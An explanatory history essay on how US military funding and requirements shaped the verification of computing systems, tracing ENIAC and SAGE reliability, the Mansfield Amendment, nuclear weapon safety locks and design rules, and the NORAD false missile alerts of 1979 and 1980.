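# How military sponsorship shaped which properties of computing systems were verified

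## Verification and the sponsor's part in it

Military money funded the early development of electronic computing in the United States. The Army paid for ENIAC, the country's first electronic digital computer, and MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, a history of computer security, call the US military the world's most important customer for computer systems from the 1940s onward. At different times, the US Department of Defense has also paid people to show that a computer would run without failing, that it would keep secret files from users without clearance, or that intruders could not take it over. Engineers call the checking behind such evidence verification, and whoever pays for it has some say in what they check. How much say the military has had, and with what results, is now relevant to the AI models that armed forces buy.

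### A lock, a program and a proof

A small program might control a door lock by reading digits from a keypad and moving a bolt. A *property* is a true-or-false statement about how a system behaves, such as "the bolt never withdraws unless the last four digits match the stored code". A *specification* is the written statement of what the system must do, and for a very simple lock that one sentence might be all of it. *Verification* means checking that the lock meets its specification, by test, analysis or proof. *Validation* means checking that the specification describes what the people in the building need. *Assurance* is the evidence that justifies confidence in a property. A lock may be sound even if nobody has examined it, and a lock with many test reports may still fail.

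Testing the lock means entering digits and watching the bolt. A tester could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in a day. But the program has a memory, so its response to a key press may depend on earlier presses, and a fault might appear only after one particular run of twelve digits. There are a trillion such runs, and a rig that tried a thousand per second would need about 32 years to try them all.

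Larger programs are far harder to test exhaustively. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) explains that a test run follows a single path through the code, while the number of paths grows at least exponentially with the code's size. Testers therefore pick a sample and hope that it generalises. Often it does not, and deployed software turns out to have faults in lines that the tests ran, but not in the way that would have exposed them. MacKenzie and Pottinger recount that a Pentagon task force on computer security had reached a similar view by 1970, when it described an operating system as "impossible to exhaustively test".

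A proof covers every run at once. For the lock, it relies on the fact that a single instruction withdraws the bolt and the program reaches that instruction only after a successful comparison with the stored code. The rest is induction on the number of key presses. Before the first press the bolt has not moved, so the property holds. Suppose it has held for the first *n* presses. At the next press the program can withdraw the bolt only if it finds a match, so the property holds for *n* + 1 presses, and therefore for any number. *Formal verification* is mathematical proof of this kind applied to real systems, usually with a computer checking each step.

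There is good experimental evidence that verification reduces bugs. In 2005 the French laboratory INRIA released CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) with proofs for its internal algorithms. Six years later Yang and colleagues fed randomly generated programs to several compilers. According to the National Academies, they found hundreds of bugs in the mainstream compilers and only a handful in CompCert, all in a part of it that INRIA had not proved.

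A proof cannot fix a bad specification, however. The lock's specification sets no limit on wrong guesses. A burglar who enters a code every two seconds can try all 10,000 in under six hours, and the theorem still holds because the bolt withdraws only on a match. The specification also does not require the door to open when the fire alarm sounds, and a program that never opens the door would satisfy it. These are failures of validation, and more verification would not reveal them. The National Academies give a software equivalent. If the specification tells a service to read a line of input and execute it, engineers can establish with high assurance that the service will execute whatever anyone sends, "but not whether it should".

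A second weakness is that proofs concern a model, which may leave out timing or misdescribe the hardware, for example by assuming that a bolt always slides when a worn one can stick. Proofs also differ in what they model. A *design proof* shows that a system's specification has some property, but the programmers may then depart from the specification by mistake. A *code proof* covers the program that runs. This difference matters in much of the history of military verification, since design proofs take less work and came first.

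Even the cheaper kind of formal verification is expensive. Writing the model can be as hard as writing the code, few engineers know the methods, and they are hard to apply to old software that wasn't written with proof in mind. Industry hardly used formal methods before the end of the 1980s. Someone had to be willing to pay for a proof and had to decide what to prove.

### How a sponsor acts

*Sponsors* shape a technology by paying for research, buying systems, setting standards or running evaluations, and the US military has done all four. A sponsor's concerns influence which properties are verified. A building owner who fears burglars, for example, will pay for a proof that the bolt stays shut and may never ask about the fire alarm, while a fire inspector would start with the alarm.

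Research grants have their influence earliest, before there is a product to inspect. The Office of Naval Research, founded in 1946, supported work on numerical analysis and a pioneering computer at MIT. In 1962 ARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research (DARPA since 1972), opened a computing office. Within two years it was giving computer science more money than all other federal agencies combined, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Grants do not have to come with instructions. The council stresses ARPA's "light touch", under which a programme manager with an idea had to convince only two superiors. J.C.R. Licklider, the office's first head, presented a large MIT project on shared computers to the military as research on command and control, though his own aim was interactive computing for everybody.

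Buyers influence computer design through their requirements. IBM built its 701 computer, the "Defense Calculator", partly because it was assured that the nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore would each take at least one. When Livermore commissioned a supercomputer in 1955, it required bidders to use transistors instead of vacuum tubes, and the National Research Council judges that this specification alone advanced the state of the art.

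A standard states which properties a product must have and what evidence will count, and an evaluation body examines the evidence and gives a verdict. Together they can apply to products that no military grant paid for. At a computing conference in 1967, Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency, which protects classified government communications, argued that an authority must approve the software that controls a shared computer, and so somebody must be able to demonstrate the software's security to that authority. The Pentagon later created a computer security evaluation centre and the rating criteria known as the Orange Book.

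The National Research Council also gives the best figures for the scale of the money.

| Period | Measure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Federal spending on computing research and development, against industry's | three times as much |
| 1950s | Share of IBM's research and development under federal contracts | more than half |
| 1963 | The same share | 35% |
| 1979 | Federal share of all US computer research and development | 15% |
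| 1976–95 | Pentagon's share of federal money for computer science research | about 60% |
| 1976–94 | National Science Foundation's share of that money | 20% |

The rows up to 1979 cover all federal funding, including money from civilian agencies, although Cold War defence needs drove most of the early spending. Some companies, including Honeywell and RCA, financed most of their own work even in the 1960s. The Pentagon's 60% also does not show how agencies divided the work. The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, paid for 40 to 45% of *basic* research in computer science in most of those years.

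The federal government now funds less than a fifth of American research and development, War on the Rocks reports, and the Pentagon has to seek out and adapt commercial technology where it once led the research. A sponsor in that position depends more on the requirements it can write into contracts and evaluations than on its grants.

### The Mansfield Amendment

In Public Law 91-121 (1969), the U.S. Congress barred the Pentagon from funding any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The clause is named after Senator Mike Mansfield. *Physics Today* reported in early 1970 that some researchers feared having to defend their work to militant students once they had called it militarily relevant, while many others welcomed the prospect of less military influence on campus.

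The Mansfield Amendment had little immediate effect. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reviewed it at Mansfield's request. Its report, *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, records that the armed services disqualified 434 of about 6,600 projects. Of these, 220 involved 1970 funds, totaling about $8.8 million, or roughly 2% of the research budget. The Pentagon had issued no common guidance, so reviewers improvised. Army headquarters reinstated 14 of the 28 current projects that its field offices had rejected. The Navy dropped a fourteen-year study of tooth decay, reasoning that most sailors did not serve long enough for it to matter. ARPA, the main sponsor of computing, disqualified no projects.

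Congress soon softened the test as well. *Public Law 91-441* (1970) required only that research that contractors charged to the government have a "potential relationship" to a military function, in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense. By 1988 the permanent statute on defence research contained the same phrase, according to the notes to the U.S. Code (2011).

The National Research Council nevertheless credits the amendment and the mood behind it with a lasting effect, shortening time horizons and shifting much basic computing research from DARPA to the National Science Foundation. This is plausible, but the amendment's effect is hard to separate from that of other causes. The Vietnam War was squeezing research budgets in the same years, and George Heilmeier, who directed DARPA from 1975 to 1977, came from industry and pressed for applications. Some programme managers thought compliance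 would mean little more than rewriting project descriptions.

### Did the money change the science?

Historians have debated the sponsor's influence most fully in the case of physics. Paul Forman opened the dispute in 1987 with *Behind Quantum Electronics*, a long, heavily quantitative article whose main figures Kaiser (2020) presents in an MIT lecture. Funding for basic physics research in the United States grew 25-fold in the fifteen years from the eve of the Second World War. The share from defence-related agencies rose from 96% in 1949 to 98% in 1954, even though Congress had created the National Science Foundation in between. These agencies include the Atomic Energy Commission, which was nominally civilian but responsible for nuclear weapons. Forman concluded that military money had redirected American physics and that physicists enjoyed only "the illusion of autonomy".

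Daniel Kevles replied in *Cold war and hot physics* (1990). He accepts that defence agencies were the main patrons of civilian science from 1945 to 1957, and says that physics diversified as a result, with particle physics flourishing alongside fields of direct military use. Most physicists welcomed it. Kevles argues that there was no "true" physics from which the military could have led them astray, and so no undistorted course to compare with the actual one.

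The disagreement is about the baseline. Military patronage looks like an addition to physics if the alternative was no funding, but it may look like a diversion if the alternative was a civilian patron spending the same sums. Neither alternative happened, so counting dollars cannot decide between them.

Closer studies complicate both positions. Wang, in *The politics of big science in the Cold War*, found that Stanford physicists who wanted a giant accelerator in the 1950s privately preferred the Navy to the Atomic Energy Commission as a patron because it left universities more freedom. But Benjamin Wilson argued in 2015 that the hope of shooting down missiles with lasers gave rise to the field of nonlinear optics, as Physics Today relates. Wolfe, in *Defending Cold War Science*, accepts Forman's point that the money came with conditions, but warns that historians who only trace the funding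 see only the areas that interested the military. Computer scientists have also worried about military influence on their field. The Scientist's *Does DOD Funding Skew Computer Science Research?* describes a study, for a committee of their main professional society, that raised serious questions about the Pentagon's outsized contribution and the influence that came with it.

A sponsor's influence is easier to trace in verification than in the course of a whole science, because verification is a narrower subject and a demand for a property usually leaves a dated document naming the office that made it. Research that followed such a demand is evidence of influence, and the evidence is stronger if other buyers of similar machines, such as banks or airlines, paid to verify something else. It would be stronger still if the sponsor's demands changed and engineers then followed the change. Influence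 looks doubtful where researchers were already working on the property before the money came, or where civilian sponsors verified the same thing at the same time. A large share of the funding proves little by itself, as Licklider's dealings with his own employer suggest.

Four questions make it possible to compare cases as far apart as ENIAC and today's AI models:

1. Which property did somebody demand, and how exactly did they state it?
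2. Who demanded it, and through which channel?
3. What evidence did they accept: a successful run, a failed attack, a design proof, a code proof, a supplier's word?
4. What did they leave unchecked?

For the lock, the answers would be a bolt that stays shut, an owner who fears burglars, a proof about the program, and the fire alarm. The fourth question is the hardest to answer for military systems because, as MacKenzie and Pottinger caution, much of the record of computer security remains classified. Somebody may have checked a property in secret even if nobody has published any evidence for it.

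## ENIAC and SAGE: keeping the machine running

When the US Army paid for ENIAC, its first electronic computer, it was uncertain whether the machine would run long enough to finish a calculation. The Army's Ordnance Department wanted it for firing tables, which told gunners how far away a shell would land at each angle of fire. Because air resistance rules out a simple formula, human computers took a shell's position and speed, worked out both a moment later, and repeated the step hundreds or thousands of times. According to *The Electronic Computers, Part 3*, a history of ENIAC, the proving ground at Aberdeen, Maryland, took until 1936 to finish the tables it began after the First World War. *The ENIAC Story* (Weik, 1961) reports that one 60-second trajectory took 20 hours with a desk calculator, 15 minutes on a mechanical analyser and 30 seconds on ENIAC.

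The June 1943 contract with the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School provided $61,700 for six months of research and a report. Nine supplements raised the total to $486,804 and added delivery of a working machine, according to the U.S. Army Ordnance Corps' *Electronic Computers Within the Ordnance Corps* (1961). The terms quoted there do not specify how long ENIAC had to run between failures. Paul Gillon, the officer responsible, mainly wanted an operating machine soon. When mercury delay lines were proposed as a higher-capacity memory, he insisted on proven counting circuits and obtained a separate contract to try the delay lines in a second computer, EDVAC.

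Gillon had expected strong opposition, and leading scientists on the National Defense Research Committee, which coordinated wartime research, did not support the project. They worried mainly about the vacuum tubes, glass devices with heated filaments that burn out much as light bulbs do. An encyclopedia biography, *J. Presper Eckert*, gives the sceptics' calculation. If a tube lasts 3,000 hours on average, a machine with 17,468 of them would lose 17,468 / 3,000 = 5.8 tubes an hour, or one every ten minutes, and few useful calculations would finish before a tube failed.

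### Eckert's methods

In their calculation, the sceptics assumed that tubes in ENIAC would fail as often as tubes anywhere else. J. Presper Eckert, the chief engineer, set out to make ENIAC's tubes fail less often.

Tubes tend to fail either early, from manufacturing faults, or late, from wear. Eckert therefore ran new tubes for a while, a practice called burn-in, and installed only those that still worked. He also ran parts below their ratings so they stayed cooler and aged more slowly. The University of Pennsylvania's *J. Presper Eckert* puts the circuits at about a quarter of the tubes' normal voltage, while the Ordnance history describes current, voltage and power only as "below their normal ratings". The operators also left the power on, because tubes tended to fail when it was switched back on.

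Resistors and tubes vary from one to the next, and their values drift with age even when they don't fail. Eckert's rules therefore required circuits to work with parts anywhere in their permitted range, including the worst case. The circuits represented numbers by the presence or absence of pulses rather than by the size of a voltage, so a weakened tube could still give the right digit.

The engineers built ENIAC from plug-in units, each holding several dozen tubes. When a tube failed, technicians could swap the whole unit, restart the machine and look for the bad tube later.

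### How often did the tubes fail?

Published accounts of how often ENIAC failed seem hard to reconcile. In an interview recorded in 1989, Computerwoche's *ENIAC co-inventor explodes myths*, Eckert said that a tube failed about every two days and that his team could locate the problem within 15 minutes. He dismissed as a myth the popular story that a man ran around with a box of tubes and had to change one every few minutes. The Computer History Museum's *ENIAC tube change* gives a similar rate, one tube every day or two, but says the maintenance team learned over time to make the repair in 15 minutes. However, an Army survey of December 1955, *A Survey of Domestic Electronic Digital Computing Systems*, puts ENIAC's average error-free run at only 5.6 hours.

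Part of the explanation is that ENIAC's performance changed greatly over its life. Beebe's *core* (2018), a mailing-list summary of *ENIAC in Action*, reports that in the early years only about one hour in 24 went to useful runs. The thousands of soldered joints caused trouble, as did the tubes. Operators generally reran a problem to check the answer, and often got a different one. Haigh, Priestley and Rope, in *Engineering "The Miracle of the ENIAC"*, use the operators' log to date the main improvement. On 23 April 1948 the operators recorded "no progress" and suggested a major overhaul. Five days later Nick Metropolis, a physicist running a nuclear weapons calculation, slowed the machine's clock from 100 to 60 kilohertz, and reliable operation became normal.

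The figures in these accounts also measure different things. In 1955 ENIAC ran for 113 good hours a week out of 164 attempted. At 5.6 hours per error-free run, that is about 20 interruptions a week, but one dead tube every two days would account for only three or four. The Ordnance history attributes 90% of service interruptions to tubes, which would be 18 a week. The most likely explanation is that the Army also counted tubes that had weakened or worked only intermittently, while Eckert counted only those that died.

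The sceptics were very wrong on either count. One failure every 48 hours among 17,468 tubes is about 840,000 tube-hours per failure, 280 times the ordinary tube life of 3,000 hours. Eighteen failures in a 168-hour week is about 160,000 tube-hours per failure, more than 50 times the ordinary life. Both figures are failure rates for tubes in the middle of their lives, because technicians replaced tubes as they aged. No single tube lasted 840,000 hours, which is 96 years.

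ENIAC was still not very dependable by later standards. In 1955 it lost 51 hours a week, or about two and a half hours per interruption, far more than the 15 minutes Eckert quoted for finding a failed tube. If errors came at random, the chance of a twelve-hour night without one was only about 12%. But ENIAC was fast enough to be useful despite its interruptions, because a trajectory took half a minute and the Army could run it again.

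### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Running a calculation twice and comparing the answers is a simple form of redundancy. EDVAC had two arithmetic units that performed every computation at the same time, and it halted if they disagreed. A disagreement between two units doesn't show which one is wrong, but with a third, a machine can take the majority answer.

In lectures at the California Institute of Technology in January 1952, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how far this idea could go. The lectures became *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. In the simplest arrangement, three identical units feed a "majority organ", which passes on whichever output at least two of them give. Lyons and Vanderkulk, who applied the scheme to computers in 1962, called the majority organ a voting circuit.

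Suppose that each unit gives a wrong answer with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that the voter is perfect. The vote goes wrong if exactly two units fail, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

If each unit fails once in 100 operations, the trio fails about three times in 10,000. Voting has no benefit when each unit's failure probability *p* is 1/2, and it makes failure more likely when *p* is higher.

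Real voters also fail. If the voter errs once in 100 operations, like the units it checks, the whole arrangement errs with probability 0.0103, slightly more than a single unit alone. No single output can be more reliable than the last component that produces it. Von Neumann therefore proposed carrying each signal on a bundle of lines instead of one. The bundle means 1 if nearly all its lines carry 1, and 0 if very few do. A small network that works on whole bundles replaces each original component, and further stages of voting bring stray lines back into agreement with the majority. Leverentz and Thomas (2018), in *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms*, summarise the result that enough redundancy can push the probability of error towards zero. But for components that err once in 200 operations, von Neumann estimated that a bundle would need thousands of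 lines.

A scientist interviewed by Web of Stories describes another project, with von Neumann as its consultant, that tried to build a reliable computer from elements that were right only slightly more than half the time.

All of these results depend on the copies failing independently. A majority vote among three computers will usually correct errors caused by separate tube faults, but not an error in a program they all run, because all three will produce the same wrong answer.

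### Whirlwind and SAGE

Air defence needed much more reliability than firing tables did. A computer that tracks aircraft by radar has to keep up with them, so it can't make up for a failure by redoing the work later. Whirlwind, the MIT computer that the Office of Naval Research had supported, became the test machine for this work after the Soviet Union exploded an atomic bomb in 1949.

Whirlwind's engineers described their methods at a conference in December 1951, in papers collected in the American Institute of Electrical Engineers' *Review of Electronic Digital Computers* (1952). The most important method was marginal checking. For an hour a day, technicians ran the computer with the voltage on part of its circuitry shifted away from normal. A tube that was wearing out would fail this test while it still worked at normal voltage, so they could replace it before it spoiled a calculation.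 Norman Taylor, one of the engineers, estimated that the method caught 50 to 70% of failures. It did not catch sudden faults, such as a loose joint.

Military money also improved the parts. Sylvania designed a tube for Whirlwind and made it in a pilot plant with special attention to cleanliness. In one type of circuit, fewer than 0.5% of these tubes failed per 1,000 hours. In flip-flops, the circuits that stored single digits, the failure rate was 20 times higher, so reliability also depended on circuit design.

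Taylor's colleague Robert Everett thought even a well-maintained computer would not be reliable enough for some real-time work. A month before von Neumann's lectures, he recommended using three or more identical machines. If each works 98% of the time and they fail independently, a given machine is down for about half an hour a day (0.02 × 24 hours), two given machines are down together for about a quarter of an hour a month (0.02² × 720 hours), and all three are down together for about four minutes a year (0.02³ × 8,760 hours).

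By 1954 Whirlwind was running the Cape Cod System, a trial version of the air-defence network SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment). *Analysis of Recent Performance Records for the Whirlwind Computer System* (Rich, 1955) records every stoppage over 20 weeks. There were 244, one for every 10.6 hours of running, and they lasted 22.8 minutes on average. Technicians replaced 437 tubes, only 35 of which had caused or could have caused an interruption. They found the other 92% during scheduled maintenance.

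| Machine | Tubes | Average hours between errors or stoppages | Usable share of operating time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC, 1955 | 17,468 | 5.6 | 69% |
| EDVAC, 1955 | 3,563 | 8 | 79% |
| Ferranti Mark I, 1954–55 | 3,300 | 2 | 90% |
| Whirlwind with Cape Cod equipment, 1954–55 | about 12,700 | 10.6 | 96.5% |

The last column makes Whirlwind look somewhat more reliable than it was, because Rich left out failures in newly installed equipment and about an hour and a quarter of preventive maintenance a day. Even so, Whirlwind ran longer between stoppages than EDVAC, with more than three times as many tubes.

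SAGE opened its first centre in 1958. Each centre combined reports from many radars, tracked the aircraft and directed fighters towards intruders. IBM built the computers based on the Whirlwind work, and the Air Force installed them in pairs, so that one could run the air defence while the other stood by or was being maintained. Marginal checking carried over too. Loewen (2005), recalling the SAGE computer on a mailing list, writes that the checks usually gave warning of which tubes were about to fail.

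The pairing worked well. Morton Astrahan and John Jacobs, two of the computer's designers, reported in 1983 that over two years in the late 1970s both machines at a site were down for maintenance at the same time for a little under four hours a year. Everett's method predicts almost the same figure, 3.5 hours a year, for two independent machines that each work 98% of the time. However, including causes outside the computers, such as air conditioning, raised the total to about a day a year, since a second computer helps little if both depend on the same cooling.

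Civilian users also wanted reliable machines. The Census Bureau put its UNIVAC through acceptance tests in 1951, and Cambridge University charted the hours its EDSAC spent in use and under repair. The military asked for much greater reliability, around the clock, and paid for special tubes and duplicate computers to get it.

### AGREE: reliability becomes a contract term

Rich's figures came from engineers studying a machine they already had, but a buyer needs evidence before accepting delivery. In 1952 the Pentagon and the electronics industry set up the Advisory Group on Reliability of Electronic Equipment (AGREE). Its 1957 report defined reliability as the probability that equipment will perform a specified function without failure, under given conditions and for a given time. It proposed that contracts should state a minimum reliability and that suppliers should show by test that their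 equipment reached it. The tests exposed equipment to heat, cold, vibration and repeated switching on and off. Military standards then adopted this approach.

If failures occur at a constant average rate, equipment with a mean time between failures of *m* hours will run for *t* hours without failing with probability e^(−*t*/*m*). If the contract requires a mean of 100 hours, equipment that only just meets it has a 10% chance of running for 230 hours without a failure, and worse equipment has a smaller chance. A run of 230 hours without a failure is therefore good evidence that the supplier has met the requirement. To demonstrate a mean of 10,000 hours in the same way, the supplier would need 23,000 hours of running, spread over many units or several years.

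AGREE gave the Pentagon a stated property, a test for it, and grounds for refusing delivery, none of which appears in the quoted terms of the ENIAC contract. The result still depends on how "specified function" and "given conditions" are defined. A radar that runs for 230 hours on a vibrating table can withstand that vibration, but the test doesn't show how it would perform under conditions nobody specified.

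### Programs, jamming and attack

None of this work established that the programs were correct. Rich sorted Whirlwind's stoppages into eight categories, including tubes, wiring, blown fuses and weaknesses in the equipment's design, but had no category for program errors. Repeating a run on ENIAC could expose an intermittent fault, but a mistake in the equations or the wiring plan would give the same wrong answer each time. "Programmers make many mistakes", Everett wrote in 1951, and techniques for dealing with them needed future development. Whirlwind's engineers recommended automatic checks for numbers too large for the machine and for instructions that did not exist. These checks could catch some mistakes, but a program could pass them all and still send a fighter to the wrong place.

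SAGE's value in war was even less certain. An attacker could jam the radars by flooding them with noise or false echoes, and a computer that was working perfectly would then track the wrong targets or none. The centres stood above ground, where a nuclear weapon could destroy both of a centre's computers at once. The Air Force had some evidence in SAGE's favour from flying its own bombers against the network and feeding it simulated raids, and psychologists ran separate experiments on air-defence crews. But American planners chose the routes and the jamming in those exercises, and could only estimate what Soviet crews would do. The historian Paul Edwards, in *The Closed World* (1996), doubted that SAGE would have worked in a real war.

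No bomber attack ever tested SAGE, and its main task had begun to change before the first centre opened. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, which SAGE's fighters could not intercept however reliably its computers ran. SAGE still had lasting effects on computing, including a part in the origins of time-sharing.

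## Nuclear weapons: working when ordered and never otherwise

The Army and the Air Force mainly wanted ENIAC and SAGE to keep running. Nuclear weapons were an early case in which the US military also required a machine to stay inert unless the right person had ordered it to work. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, says that a weapon must always detonate on its target when the President authorises it, and never "in any other environment or for any other reason". Insiders call this the always/never rule.

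### Why the two demands conflict

Early atomic bombs had removable cores, which crews kept apart from the rest of the weapon until shortly before use. A crash could scatter such a bomb but not set off a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s designers began sealing the nuclear material inside at the factory. The new weapons were ready sooner, but only switches now kept stray electricity from the detonators. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes the consequences as seen from inside Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons. When Sandia proposed an extra safety switch for missile warheads, the Army objected that it would reduce reliability.

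The Army's argument was reasonable. Suppose a switch fails to close one time in 100 when it should and closes one time in 100 when it should not, independently of other switches.

| Arrangement | Weapon fails to arm when ordered | Weapon arms by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| One switch | 1% | 1% |
| Three in a row, all of which must close | 3% | 0.0001% |
| Three side by side, any of which is enough | 0.0001% | 3% |
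| Three with a majority vote | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Each switch added in series makes a weapon less likely to detonate by accident but more likely to fail when ordered to detonate. Von Neumann's majority voting, which requires two of three switches to agree, reduces both risks. However, it takes up space in a cramped weapon, and a single fire can damage all three switches at once.

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear weapons. One came down by parachute. The break-up and fall had damaged or activated three of its four safety mechanisms. Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, later wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. Investigators had found the same kind of switch in the armed position on other flights, after short circuits or mistakes by the crew.

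### Permissive action links

A *permissive action link* (PAL) is a coded lock that prevents a weapon from arming or launching until someone enters the right number. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), an internal history, traces the PAL to work on accidents. Sandia's Donald Wilkes had invented a switch that closed only on a particular series of electrical pulses. Engineers wanted such a switch for demolition charges, which do not fly or fall and so give a sensor nothing distinctive to detect. In December 1960, Harold Agnew of Los Alamos accompanied Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy on a tour of NATO sites. The committee was worried about who really had custody of American weapons there, and Agnew realised that Wilkes's switch could serve as a lock. The lock was originally called a "prescribed action link", but the armed services insisted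 on changing "prescribed" to "permissive".

President Kennedy ordered the locks on 6 June 1962 for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. The order, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), came with a memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who estimated that the programme would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964. Wiesner listed four things a lock might be for, in order of technical difficulty:

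1. stopping a single deranged person;
2. meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. preventing unauthorised use by American or allied troops during a crisis or a battle;
4. making a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it.

He thought the available locks would give "probably decisive" protection against a deranged individual and would deter troops from acting on their own. They could not stop a determined captor who had time to work on the weapon, because that would require a weapon that destroyed itself when tampered with. He wrote that legal control was beyond the scope of his review. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy also wondered whether the arrangements with NATO allies "actually conformed to law", but his question was about who held the weapons, not whether a particular order to fire them would be lawful.

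Later permissive action links were much harder to bypass. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, quotes a weapons designer who compared bypassing one to "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end".

But even a perfect PAL verifies only that the code is correct, not who is entering it, how they got it, or why. Its value therefore depends on who knows the code, and here the two demands conflict again. If only a distant headquarters has it, an enemy can disable the weapons by cutting communications, and no redundancy inside the weapon will help. Wiesner's answer was that commanders could release the code to the American custodian in the field if circumstances demanded it. That would return both readiness and control to their previous levels.

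Blair (2015), a former launch officer, maintained that before 1977 Minuteman crews unlocked their missiles by setting a panel to eight zeroes, a code they all knew. But Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reported that the Air Force had told Congress nobody ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman. If Blair is right, the lock met its specification for years but added almost no control over the missiles.

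### One in a million, without a test

The Pentagon set numerical limits on the risk of accidents. One early study assumed that the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters, and proposed a maximum annual probability of one in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 for atomic bombs. By the mid-1960s a typical requirement was one in a million, but it often did not specify whether this meant per weapon, per year or per accident.

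Carl Walske, the Defense Secretary's assistant for atomic energy, saw a political problem in the ambiguity. As Stevens reconstructs Walske's arithmetic, if one in a million applied to each weapon, a stockpile of about 10,000 would have a one in 100 chance of an accidental detonation, which no official could defend. Sandia's engineers had meant one in a million *per accident*. Walske kept that figure and added a stricter one for everyday conditions of one in a billion per weapon, or one in 100,000 for the whole stockpile.

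Ullrich (2017), in *Turning Point*, reproduces the criteria for bombs from Walske's letter of 14 March 1968.

| Situation | Maximum probability of a premature nuclear detonation |
|---|---|
| Normal storage and operation, before the pre-arm signal | 1 in 1,000,000,000 per bomb lifetime |
| Abnormal conditions such as a crash or fire, before the pre-arm signal | 1 in 1,000,000 per exposure or accident |
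| After the pre-arm signal, where the explosion would endanger the aircraft | 1 in 1,000 |

The first two figures remain requirements for all American nuclear weapons, according to the Department of Defense handbook. Walske's wording limits them to detonations caused by "component malfunctions" in the absence of input signals, so they do not cover a detonation caused by someone sending valid signals for the wrong reason.

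No test could show that a weapon met these limits. By the reasoning behind the AGREE reliability tests, good evidence that the chance of detonation in an accident was below one in a million would require about 2.3 million accidents without a detonation. The United States recorded more than 30 nuclear weapon accidents and incidents between 1951 and 1960. Even if every one had been a fair test of a complete weapon, 30 without a detonation would support a limit of only about one in 13.

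Some contractors calculated the probability instead, by estimating how often each part would fail and combining the estimates. Stevens, who led Sandia's new safety department from 1968, called the results "unsupportable" and agreed with a colleague at Sandia's Livermore branch not to attach such numbers to safety analyses. His engineers exposed components to fire and other abuse to see what would happen. Circuit boards melted and formed new connections, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. The team filled a "burned board room" with the remains to show managers and visiting officials.

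Since they could not predict every accident, the engineers looked for a design whose safety depended less on the details. Weaver sets out its four principles:

- **Isolation.** A metal barrier encloses the detonators and firing circuits and keeps outside electricity away from them.
- **Incompatibility.** The arming signal has to pass through a switch called a strong link, which opens the way only for a complex pattern of pulses that lightning or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce. A wrong pattern locks the switch.
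- **Inoperability.** A fire hot enough to breach the barrier first destroys a weak link, a part without which the weapon cannot detonate.
- **Independence.** Each weapon has more than one such safety subsystem, and no single fault should defeat them all.

The figure of one in a million depends on the last principle, independence. A laboratory can test a subsystem enough to support a failure rate of one in 1,000. If two subsystems fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, and with three it is one in a billion. But if one accident in 10,000 defeats both subsystems in the same way, the true probability is at least one in 10,000, a hundred times the limit. Weaver is confident that a properly built weapon meets the criteria in any kind of accident, though he acknowledges that independence becomes harder to achieve as designs grow more complex. The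 physical reasoning is convincing, and tests and computer models of the parts support it. But the one-in-a-million figure is much less certain than the claim that these weapons are far safer than those of 1961.

The military was slow to adopt the design. In 1990, more than twenty years after Sandia recommended it, only half the stockpile had it, and a Department of Defense safety manual called for advanced safety technology only where "consistent with cost and operational feasibility". Readiness could also take priority over safety after a weapon had the new parts. The B61-5 bomb had a strong-link switch, but the old F-4 aircraft that carried it on alert in Europe could not send the pulse pattern in flight. Stevens argued that the loading crew should enter the pattern as late as possible. The Air Force instead bypassed the switch when loading the bombs, so they stood on alert without one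 of their two safety features.

### The false warnings of 1979 and 1980

A weapon that works perfectly can still go off for a bad reason if the people who order its use are misinformed. The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters in Colorado, combined satellite and radar data to warn of missile attacks. Its designers faced a version of the always/never conflict, since sensors that miss no launch will also react to many other things. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) report in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that duty officers conferred about a possible threat to North America 78 times in 1979, in addition to holding 1,544 routine conferences.

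On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, falsely showed a massive Soviet attack. Ten fighters and the President's airborne command post took off, though the President was not aboard. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion and says that NORAD's computers were being tested with software that simulated an attack, and that its output somehow reached the live display. After months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

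The second alarm began at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. The Strategic Air Command's screens showed two missiles from submarines and, 18 seconds later, more. Bomber crews started their engines. To check that the lines worked, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. A 46-cent chip had failed and was replacing some of the zeros with twos. To find the fault, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration, and on 6 June the system set off another alarm. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that even then engineers could not get the suspect chip to fail again in tests.

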